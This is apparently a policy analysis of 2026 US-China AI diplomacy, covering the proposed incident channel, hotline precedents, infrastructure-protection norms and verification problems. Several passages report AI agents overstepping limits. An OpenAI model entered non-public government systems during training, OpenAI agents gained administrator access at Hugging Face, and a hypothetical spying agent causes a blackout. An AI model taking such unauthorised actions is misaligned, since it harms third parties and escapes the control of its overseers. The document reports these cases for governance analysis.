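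Former American officials sometimes favor talks for reasons that wouldn't reassure Beijing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy there, calls dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She says it lets the United States see what China is doing in AI and understand its vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a sensible argument to make to Americans who think talking is a favor to China, but a Chinese official who read it might decide to reveal as little as possible.

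Chinese scholars tend to argue that rivalry makes cooperation more necessary. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies center, says that treating every advance by one country as a loss for the other makes safety cooperation hard just when both need it most. Qi Haotian, another scholar who responded to Chan, wants to start with small, practical steps on specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusions into infrastructure and financial systems. Qi also insists that safety measures should not widen technology gaps or shut countries out. That is a reasonable concern for poorer countries, but Beijing makes the same argument against American chip controls, so an American negotiator would probably hear it as a demand.

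Even Chan told reporters that his expectations for the September summit were "very low". Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, backs Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough while the major powers prepare to use the same technology against each other. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, is more hopeful. He argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring rivals together.

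In terms of the stag hunt, Greminger describes why both countries would like to cooperate, and the critics describe why neither expects the other to, so both accounts can be right. Qi's small steps are the most promising way to change those expectations, because each government can test the other without risking much. If Washington reports a criminal group that is using American models against Chinese banks, it loses almost nothing and learns something from whether Beijing reciprocates.

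## What have the two governments agreed, and how would an incident channel work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government has published rules for the channel, and it is unclear whether it is working yet. The channel could stop one country from retaliating for an attack that the other never ordered. But a guilty government would also deny involvement, so a message has to contain evidence to be useful.

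### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments described their AI diplomacy differently from the start. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced on May 19 that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, Boeing aircraft and rare earths but not AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Trump and Bessent had confirmed the plan only informally.

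The Washington Examiner, in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), cited a July Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the AI talks would take place in September before Xi's visit to Washington. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, expected them to be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

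At a meeting in New York on September 20 that also covered trade, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The US trade representative said chip export controls were not part of the talks. The Chinese summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

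Beijing accepted it within a week. Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then announced the dialogue and the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. But Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

### Two accounts of the agreement

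The table compares the American account, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both quote the White House's passage on AI.

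| | White House | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The two accounts differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese account never uses the term. This could matter if American officials came to apply the term only to the most capable models. An older model can also break into a power company, and the Chinese wording would clearly cover it.

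In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test models before release and how they keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel. The omission is weak evidence of Chinese doubts, since Beijing had confirmed the channel in September and the report was short.

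### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted by AsiaOne). He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second statement is narrower, because an AI system that chose by itself to jam one radar would break a rule about all military decisions but perhaps not one about major actions.

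Bessent's remarks are the main public evidence of the understanding, and neither government appears to have published a text. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding extends an earlier, narrower agreement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

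The Shenzhen understanding may do little to restrain cyberattacks. Bessent later described it as a rule that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. That rule would allow an officer to approve a hacking campaign and then leave AI agents to choose the targets, because a human would have been involved in the launch. The understanding may also not cover civilian intelligence agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. It doesn't address laboratory accidents, since nobody makes a military decision in those cases.

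It might still be useful in a crisis. If both armed forces do require an officer to approve each major attack, there should be a record of who approved it, and an agent's mistake is less likely to start a war. But neither country can check whether the other follows the rule.

### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced a separate round. Alternatively, officials may have met privately or missed the deadline.

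The understanding on military decisions is the only new result on AI that either government is known to have announced in November. Bessent reported no progress on the channel when he returned from Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists only tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' tariff truce as topics for that meeting. The leaders could still discuss AI, but neither government appears to have promised an agreement on it.

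### What the governments have not published

The governments have not said what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what the receiver would have to do. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to warn each other about an incident. They also have no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

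American descriptions of what would trigger an alert have changed. In September Bessent proposed alerts about AI incidents that amount to national security events. In November he described alerts about serious incidents involving the sender's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If a criminal used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down a hospital in Chicago, the attack would involve a Chinese model, but Beijing would have no way of seeing what the criminal did with a downloaded copy. The November wording therefore suits a model's escape from a laboratory much better than a criminal's use of a downloaded model.

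OpenAI has disclosed an incident that shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual people. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have considered the incident too minor to report, while Beijing might have considered the presence of any American AI model inside a government system serious.

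The Trump administration may also resist detailed rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). A voluntary warning easily fits that position, but a binding duty to report every escape or hand over a company's records would be harder to reconcile with it.

### A blackout traced to a Chinese laboratory

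The channel would need to handle cases worse than the earlier one, in which a Chinese laboratory's agents enter an American power company's network. Suppose the agents also interfere with the company's control system, and a city loses power. Within hours, investigators trace some of the traffic to the laboratory, but they can't tell whether Beijing ordered the attack.

Either side could send the first message. Beijing could warn Washington that a laboratory has lost control of its agents, or Washington could ask Beijing about the suspicious traffic. The victim might well ask first, because the developer may not yet know that its agents are responsible. OpenAI took nine days to suspect that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Bessent's description covers warnings about the sender's own models, so the governments would need to make clear that the victim can use the channel too.

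The trigger also has to depend on facts that officials can establish in the first few hours. A workable rule might require a message whenever an AI agent appears to have entered the other country's critical infrastructure without permission, even if it has done no damage. If the rule required proof of who was responsible, the message would come long after the decision to retaliate. But if every suspicious scan of a foreign computer counted, the staff would soon have too many alerts to read. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests agreeing on contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). With incidents sorted into classes, the two governments could send minor reports in a weekly summary and keep the urgent line for cases like the blackout.

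To send notifications, each country would need an office staffed day and night, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. The Treasury leads the American side of the talks, but it does not run American cyber defense. CISA knows the infrastructure better, and the State Department has long exchanged notifications with Moscow. In China, the Foreign Ministry can speak for the government, but it would have to get the facts from the laboratory or from security agencies. One of those agencies, the Ministry of State Security, is linked to hackers that Washington accuses of spying on the United States.

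If the two offices running the channel have staff with different expertise, they could waste the first hours of an incident. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Each office would need an engineer who can read computer logs and a diplomat with authority to reply.

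**Authentication.** The American office has to know that the message comes from Beijing. AI can imitate an official's voice, so a digital signature is better proof than a telephone call alone. The Chinese office would sign the message with a secret key, and the American office would check it with a matching public key it had received in advance. A successful check would show that the message came from the Chinese office and that nobody had altered it, but not that its contents were true. The offices should also have a second route, such as a satellite link, in case the attack has disrupted ordinary telecoms or intruders are already inside them.

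A useful warning would state when the agents left their test environment, which internet addresses and stolen accounts they were using, what they had been told to do, and whether the laboratory had stopped them. It should also state what the sender doesn't yet know. It wouldn't need to include the model's weights or explain how to exploit an unpatched flaw. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

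The American office would confirm receipt and pass the addresses and account names to the power company, which could block them at once. Blocking them would help even if nobody in Washington believed the rest of the message. Investigators would then compare the Chinese timeline with the company's own records and send back questions. The two governments could also agree that the receiving government would wait a fixed period, such as 24 hours, before publicly blaming the other or retaliating, unless the attack continued. This promise would be hard to keep after a deadly blackout, but it would give officials a reason to wait for the answers.

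### How much is a message worth?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, shows why the contents matter. Suppose that American officials are 60% sure that Beijing ordered the attack. After they receive a message, the chance that it did is

P(ordered | message) = P(message | ordered) × 0.6 ÷ [P(message | ordered) × 0.6 + P(message | innocent) × 0.4]

Here P(message | ordered) is the chance that Beijing would send this message if it had ordered the attack, and P(message | innocent) is the chance that it would send the message if it had not.

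Suppose first that the message is only a denial. Beijing would deny the attack in either case, so both chances are 100%. The result is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%, the same probability the officials started with.

Now suppose that Beijing supplies the laboratory's logs, which record the agents' instructions and actions. Handing these over is awkward for any government, but much more so for one with something to hide. If an innocent government would supply them 60% of the time and a guilty one 20% of the time, the probability of guilt falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24), or about 33%. Officials who would recommend retaliation only if they were more than half sure of guilt would change their advice after seeing the logs, but not after hearing the denial alone.

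The same method works for other messages. The figures below are invented, and the last row holds only if the early warning and the logs are independent evidence.

| What Washington receives | How likely if Beijing is innocent, compared with if it is guilty | Chance that Beijing ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A denial | Equally likely | 60% |
| No logs, after asking for them | Half as likely | 75% |
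| Logs | Three times as likely | 33% |
| A warning before the victim notices the intruder | Five times as likely | 23% |
| An early warning and logs | Fifteen times as likely | 9% |

An early warning is strong evidence of innocence, because a government that wanted its attack to succeed would rarely draw attention to it. If Beijing refused to supply logs, suspicion would rise from 60% to 75%, even allowing for the possibility that it had an innocent reason, such as protecting a company's secrets.

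Forgery could make the logs less valuable. If a guilty government could easily fake logs, and therefore supplied them 50% of the time, receiving them would lower the suspicion only to about 56%. Laboratories could make forgery harder by regularly giving a third party a digital fingerprint of their logs, which is a short code calculated from the contents. The code would not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the logs were changed later. A government could still prepare false logs in advance or leave some out.

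The other factor is how strongly officials already suspect Beijing. During a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might start out 90% sure that Beijing was responsible, and the same logs would still leave them 75% sure. Volt Typhoon's intrusions make such strong initial suspicion more likely.

### The record of hotlines

Berkowitz writes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The hotline between Washington and Moscow actually carried written messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Writing, with each side using its own language, avoided hasty remarks and poor live translation. Operators tested the link every hour.

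The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could check this claim against what the aircraft did, which made it more credible than an assurance Moscow could not verify.

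The US-Soviet hotline did not ensure that leaders told the truth. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. Carter publicly called this false.

The closest precedent for an AI channel is a June 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia. It linked the two countries' computer emergency teams so they could share technical information about malicious code. It also let the two governments send questions about cyber incidents through the centers they already used for nuclear notifications, and gave senior security officials a direct telephone line.

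On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, and only to deny the accusation, so Washington learned almost nothing from the reply. Moscow is also not publicly known to have used the links to warn anyone about NotPetya in 2017. This record gives little reason to expect a channel to help when a government has ordered the attack. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because no comparable test is publicly known.

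US officials have often had trouble getting any answer from Beijing. Lim and Kok note that they could not reach their Chinese counterparts in May 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin until about a week later. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, US diplomats struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to answer their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said that Washington had not created a suitable atmosphere for talking.

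Better equipment would not have solved these problems. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to say anything before their leaders had decided on a position, and in 2023 the refusal was a protest. Some Chinese analysts also worry that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so.

The 1999 case is the most worrying precedent for an AI accident. The United States harmed China by mistake, wanted to explain, and could not get through. When it later said it had misidentified the target, many Chinese people did not believe the explanation. If an American laboratory's AI agents stopped payments at a bank in Shanghai, Washington could face the same anger and disbelief.

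A written channel would reduce this problem, because a duty officer could receive a warning without permission to reply. Routine use would also help. The United States and Russia sent each other thousands of ordinary notifications about missiles and bombers through their nuclear centers, so the staff knew the procedure. If Washington and Beijing exchanged a test message every day and a report on minor incidents every week, their staff would know each other before a crisis. The sender could also learn more from an unanswered message, because silence would no longer be normal.

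Lim and Kok quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, who thinks anything substantive will come only after the two countries have built mutual trust. They also quote Sun, who thinks the countries only have to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities. The history of hotlines mostly supports Sun, since Washington and Moscow set theirs up a few months after coming close to nuclear war. But both of those governments wanted their hotline to work, and Beijing has not yet shown that it would answer during a dispute.

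### Could an alert expose weaknesses?

Any alert gives a rival some information. If Washington asks about an intruder in a power company, Beijing learns that someone has got in, roughly how long the Americans took to notice, and perhaps which of their detection tools work. China's hackers could use this later. If Beijing warns that a laboratory has lost control of its AI agents, it admits that its supervision failed and may reveal what its best models can do.

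This is a good reason to limit what an alert contains, but probably not to abandon the channel. The victim of an escaped agent may already have records of what the agent did, so a warning about it gives away little more. A question from the victim is riskier, but the American office could reduce the risk by sending only the addresses the intruder used, without naming the power company or describing how it found the traffic. During a military crisis, the office might decide that even this revealed too much, and the channel could then go unused when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

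A government could also report an invented laboratory accident just before a planned attack so that the victim would hesitate to respond. A warning should therefore never require the receiver to stop defending its networks. The power company should block the intruder and restore service whether or not officials believe the message, and only the decision to retaliate needs to wait.

### Companies see incidents first

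Lim and Kok describe private companies as a key element missing from the plan. AI laboratories hold the logs of their own agents, and infrastructure companies are likely to notice an intruder before the government does. The two governments can therefore share through the channel only what those companies have told them.

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face talked to each other and worked out that they were dealing with the same incident. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, its information would have had to go through Beijing and then Washington to reach OpenAI before anyone could check it. Each step would add a delay, and someone at any step might decide that the matter was too embarrassing or commercially sensitive to pass on. If each step took six hours, the information would take 18 hours to reach OpenAI and a reply would take another 18, whereas OpenAI's agents took less than 13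 hours to gain administrator access in the actual incident.

Governments could shorten this delay by requiring laboratories to report escapes within hours and to keep someone on call who can search the logs. They would probably also have to protect companies that report promptly, since a company that expects a lawsuit or a lost contract has a reason to investigate quietly before reporting. These rules would help even if the other country never answered a message, because each government would learn of accidents at its own laboratories sooner.

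The companies could also talk directly. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report from before the September summit that American officials intended to ask AI companies in both countries to share threat information. Neither government's published account of the summit's AI agreement mentions this. Engineers at two companies could compare addresses and logs much faster than diplomats could. But US agencies had accused several leading Chinese developers of copying American models that same month, so an American company might fear that it was helping a competitor or that its own government would object. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects the channel to do little to reduce competition between the companies. The companies would probably need explicit permission from both governments, and a narrow list of what they may share, before talking to each other in an emergency.

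## Could they agree to leave some targets alone?

The United States and China already accept a voluntary UN norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure. They might agree on firmer protection for a few targets, such as hospitals and bank records, because neither would gain much by attacking them. A promise not to cause damage would be much easier to check than a promise to stay out of each other's networks, but it would let each country's hackers remain inside the other's networks.

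### The norm of 2015

In June 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should use computer networks. Under one of them, listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public, if doing so would violate the state's obligations under international law.

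This wording allows a lot. A government that considers an attack lawful can also consider it compatible with the norm. An intruder who copies a power company's plans, or waits in its control system, has not damaged or impaired anything. The experts also described all 11 norms as voluntary and non-binding.

The United States had pushed for this norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. Later that year the UN General Assembly called on all members, without a vote, to be guided by the experts' report (Kastelic 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). Working groups open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and 2025.

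In 2021 the United Nations published further guidance from another group of experts. Their examples of critical infrastructure include healthcare, energy, water, finance, telecoms and elections, but each state decides what is critical. They also wrote that a victim should notify the country an attack seems to come from, and that this country should acknowledge the message, though doing so does not mean agreeing with it.

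China's latest statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), is more categorical: "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means." The ministry's examples of critical infrastructure match seven of the eight groups of industries in China's domestic regulations, but omit telecoms, where Chinese hackers have been especially active. The list is open-ended, so the omission may mean nothing, but American negotiators would want to ask about it. They would also struggle to accept that the defense industry, which is one of the examples, is off limits in a war. The word "sabotage", like the 2015 wording, does not clearly cover an intruder who waits inside a system without damaging it.

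### What the permanent UN forum has done

In July 2025, UN members agreed by consensus to create the Global Mechanism, their first permanent forum on international cybersecurity (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). So far it has mostly dealt with its own organization. A March 2026 meeting ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would help run its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

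The first full session, from July 20 to 24, went better. Delegations adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. But governments had vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part, and some of those vetoed operate the networks under discussion. The forum scheduled the first meetings of its two working groups for December 7 to 11. Its chair told delegates she was still consulting on how the groups' results would reach the 2027 session, according to a United Nations transcript.

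The forum has not adopted any new rule on infrastructure. In July, Pakistan called for clear commitments to keep healthcare, energy and water "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Any such commitment would face an old dispute over whether states need new rules. The United States and other opponents of a new treaty argue that the real problem is states' failure to follow the existing norms. China has said that states can apply those norms and develop new ones at the same time. It also signed a joint statement on the 2025 report with Russia, Iran and eight other states. Kastelic cites that statement as an example of the position of states that expect talks on a new legal regime. The forum decides by consensus, so either country can block the other's proposals.

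Washington and Beijing might therefore reach an agreement sooner on their own. In May, Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, said China was open to a cyber dialogue with the United States (Wang, 2026). In the same speech, he complained that "a certain country", apparently the United States, had openly claimed to have damaged others' infrastructure by hacking during regional conflicts.

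### Power plants, hospitals and banks in wartime

Once a war begins, the law of armed conflict applies as well. Both countries have joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and China has also joined the First Additional Protocol of 1977, which sets out detailed rules on targets. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

A power plant is normally a civilian object, which armed forces may not attack. It becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. A plant that supplies a naval base as well as a city might qualify. Even then, the attacker must avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the advantage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives dams and nuclear power stations extra protection because damage to them could release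 floodwater or radiation, but the United States does not consider itself bound by that rule.

Hospitals have the strongest protection. They lose it only if someone uses them to harm the enemy, for instance by firing from the building, and normally only after the attacker has given a warning that was ignored. A hacker may not shut down a working hospital's computers merely because it is treating wounded soldiers.

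Banks have no special protection, and the two countries might disagree about when a bank counts as a military target. *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017) explains that the United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military targets, which could include banks. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". The 2013 Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to hacking, concluded that it is not. On that view, the rules protecting civilian objects do not cover an account balance. In July 2026 the Red Cross urged governments to develop a shared understanding of how the law protects civilian data, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

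In a war over Taiwan, commanders on both sides could argue that some of the other's power stations were lawful targets, and that preparing in peacetime to attack them was ordinary military planning. A promise to spare the whole grid would require both sides to give up attacks that the law of war sometimes allows.

### Protected categories and lists of banned activities

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests that the two governments could identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao does not name any categories or activities, or explain how anyone would check compliance. She presents both ideas as ways to prevent misuse by non-state actors. But criminals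 are unlikely to follow a voluntary list, so a list would help mainly if the governments applied it to their own hackers or enforced it against people in their territory.

Suppose the two governments agreed to protect hospitals and drinking water from cyberattacks. An attack would break the agreement if it interrupted treatment or made the water unsafe. The hospital or water company would usually notice, though finding out who was responsible might take weeks.

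Some bans would be easier to check than others. If the list included releasing malicious code that spreads by itself, researchers could capture a copy and examine it. If it included letting an AI agent choose its own targets, the victim could see what the agent had done, but only the attacker's records would show whether the agent or a person had chosen the target.

Both governments might agree to protect hospitals, because attacking them brings little military benefit and a lot of public anger. Agreeing on water systems would be harder, since the same pipes may serve a military base. Each government might also worry that naming some targets would seem to permit attacks on the others. The UN experts faced the same problem in 2021 and added a sentence saying that their examples did not condone attacks on anything they had left out. The two governments could include a similar sentence in their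 own agreement.

### The integrity of financial data

Maurer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, drafted a more precise rule for the leaders of the G20 major economies. A state would promise not to conduct or knowingly support anything that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms". The promise would apply in both war and peace. The G20 does not appear to have adopted it.

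The rule protects the integrity of records, meaning their correctness. Changing account balances would break it, but copying them or stopping a bank from sending payments would not. An attack like the one Eisenbach and colleagues simulated would therefore be allowed as long as the attacker did not alter the data. Maurer and colleagues chose this focus because false records are harder to repair than an interruption, and because doubts about the records could destroy the confidence that banks depend on. Ransomware is a borderline case, since it makes records unreadable without making them false.

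Banks are well placed to detect a breach because they can compare their records with backups and with the records of banks they trade with. Small changes spread over months could be harder to find, particularly if the intruder also altered the backups.

The proposal partly avoids the problem of attribution. A victim could ask for help from any country that the attack was coming from or passing through, without first proving who had ordered it. That country would have to respond promptly, as far as its laws allowed. If it repeatedly refused, the victim would learn something about its intentions. An innocent government could also show good faith by helping.

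Both countries have reasons to accept a rule protecting financial data. A bank failure caused by false records could spread abroad, whereas a blackout mostly stays within one country or its neighbors. The United States reportedly held back from hacking Saddam Hussein's financial systems, and China has worked to make its currency part of the international monetary system. The main obstacle in Washington may be its broad view of what counts as a military target, although Maurer and colleagues think the United States could keep that view and still exempt financial data. Beijing might ask why the rule would protect its bank records but not stop American sanctions from cutting off its banks. Either government might also hesitate to give a rival's investigators information from its own networks.

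### Nuclear command systems

A nuclear command system is the set of sensors, computers and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response. If a government found an intruder in this system, it might fear that its weapons would soon stop responding, and feel pressure to use them first. It might react this way even if the intruder was only looking around. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists the use of AI models to probe such systems among the dangers that worry both countries.

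Their 2024 agreement on human control covers the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but not hacking. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to extend the principle to other strategic weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he calls a complete ban on AI inside nuclear command systems "unrealistic". By contrast, a ban on sending AI agents into the other country's systems would still let each country use AI in its own.

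Any entry by an agent would be a breach, whatever its purpose. Only the owner could detect it, and the owner might not report it because doing so would reveal a weakness to the rival. Both countries would benefit from a lower risk of a mistaken launch. China has far fewer nuclear weapons, so it has more reason to fear that an intruder could take away its ability to retaliate.

But intelligence agencies want early warning of a nuclear attack, and may be unwilling to give up a way of getting it. Another difficulty is that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. To make the rule precise, each government would have to tell its rival which systems were off limits, revealing its most sensitive targets. A vaguer rule would avoid this, but each side could interpret it to suit itself.

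The table shows how little the three rules overlap.

| Act | UN norm of 2015 | Carnegie's financial rule | Ban on agents in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a power company's plans | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hiding in its control system | Not clearly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Blacking out a city in peacetime | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| Changing bank balances in wartime | Depends on the law of war | Forbidden | Not covered |
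| Sending an AI agent to spy on nuclear command | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

### Why nobody can count hidden access

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Between inspections, satellites could watch missile silos and submarine bases. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build them.

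Access to a computer network may consist of only a stolen password, which the thief can copy. To prove its hackers had left, China would have to tell American officials where they had been and how they had got in. The Americans could then close the same routes elsewhere, including ones China used for ordinary spying. If American officials instead gave Beijing a list of the intruders they had found, Beijing would learn which ones they had missed. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors search its power companies, since the inspectors could use the visit to plan an attack.

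Even honest removal would be partly reversible. The hackers would still know how the network was built and could try to return.

Suppose both governments promise to leave each other's critical infrastructure networks, and defenders have an independent 10% chance of finding each foothold within a year. If one government secretly keeps 50 footholds, the chance that defenders find none is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. If it keeps only five, the chance is 59%. A ban on access could therefore discourage large-scale cheating even without inspections, but a government that kept a few well-chosen footholds would probably escape notice for a year.

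Finding a foothold would also not prove that the other government had broken the ban, because the intruder might be a criminal, a third country's spy or an escaped AI agent. If the ban applied only to preparing sabotage, the accused government could say its hackers were just spying. To remove that excuse, the two governments would have to ban spying on the same networks too, and neither has shown any interest in giving up espionage generally.

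The United States and China might accept a ban on hacking equipment that holds few secrets. The separate safety systems at chemical plants and nuclear power stations are good candidates, because a spy has little to learn there and an intruder's mistake could kill people. Either government would also find it hard to explain away an intrusion into one of these systems.

### Banning effects instead

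A ban on effects would forbid causing a blackout or stopping payments but would not cover access. It would be easier to check than a ban on access, mainly because the victims would notice a violation. Grid operators record when each line fails, and banks know when their payments stop. Investigators would also have far fewer cases, because long outages are much rarer than intrusions.

Investigators would still have to establish that an outage was an attack and who had carried it out, which they can rarely do quickly. ENTSO-E's experts did not publish their final report on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 until the following year, even though nobody had been trying to mislead them. But investigators of a suspected attack would have a specific event to explain, and the accused government could help by supplying evidence.

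A weakness of such a promise is that pre-positioning would continue. Volt Typhoon could stay in US networks as long as it did not cut the power. Beijing could then break the promise within minutes of deciding to, and so could Washington if it has similar access in China.

Such a promise could still be useful in peacetime. Each government would know that the other would treat an outage as a breach, which would give officials a clearer reason not to use a small blackout as a warning. The promise would be weakest at the start of a war, when both militaries might want to use their access to each other's systems. It is therefore most likely to last if it covers targets that neither side would want to hit even then, which makes hospitals and bank records better candidates than the grid.

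### When an agent exceeds its orders

AI agents make all these promises harder to keep, because a government could break one by accident. Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent only to copy documents from a Chinese power company. The agent decides it needs administrator access, overloads an old controller while looking for a way to get it, and cuts power to part of a city.

It is unclear whether this breaks the 2015 norm, because the experts wrote about intentional damage by states and did not have in mind software that makes its own decisions. EU Cyber Direct says AI introduces forms of autonomy that "strain norms written for human-directed conduct". The 2021 guidance offers a starting point by encouraging governments to put any cyber activity that could affect another country's infrastructure under "comprehensive review and oversight".

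Oversight of AI agents would have to include technical limits. An instruction to avoid hospitals is not enough, because the agent might not recognize one or might disregard the instruction. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often. It would be safer to have separate software block every connection except to networks an officer had approved. The agency would also need to log what the agent did and be able to stop it. A rival could not inspect these controls without learning about the operation, so it would have to judge them by their results.

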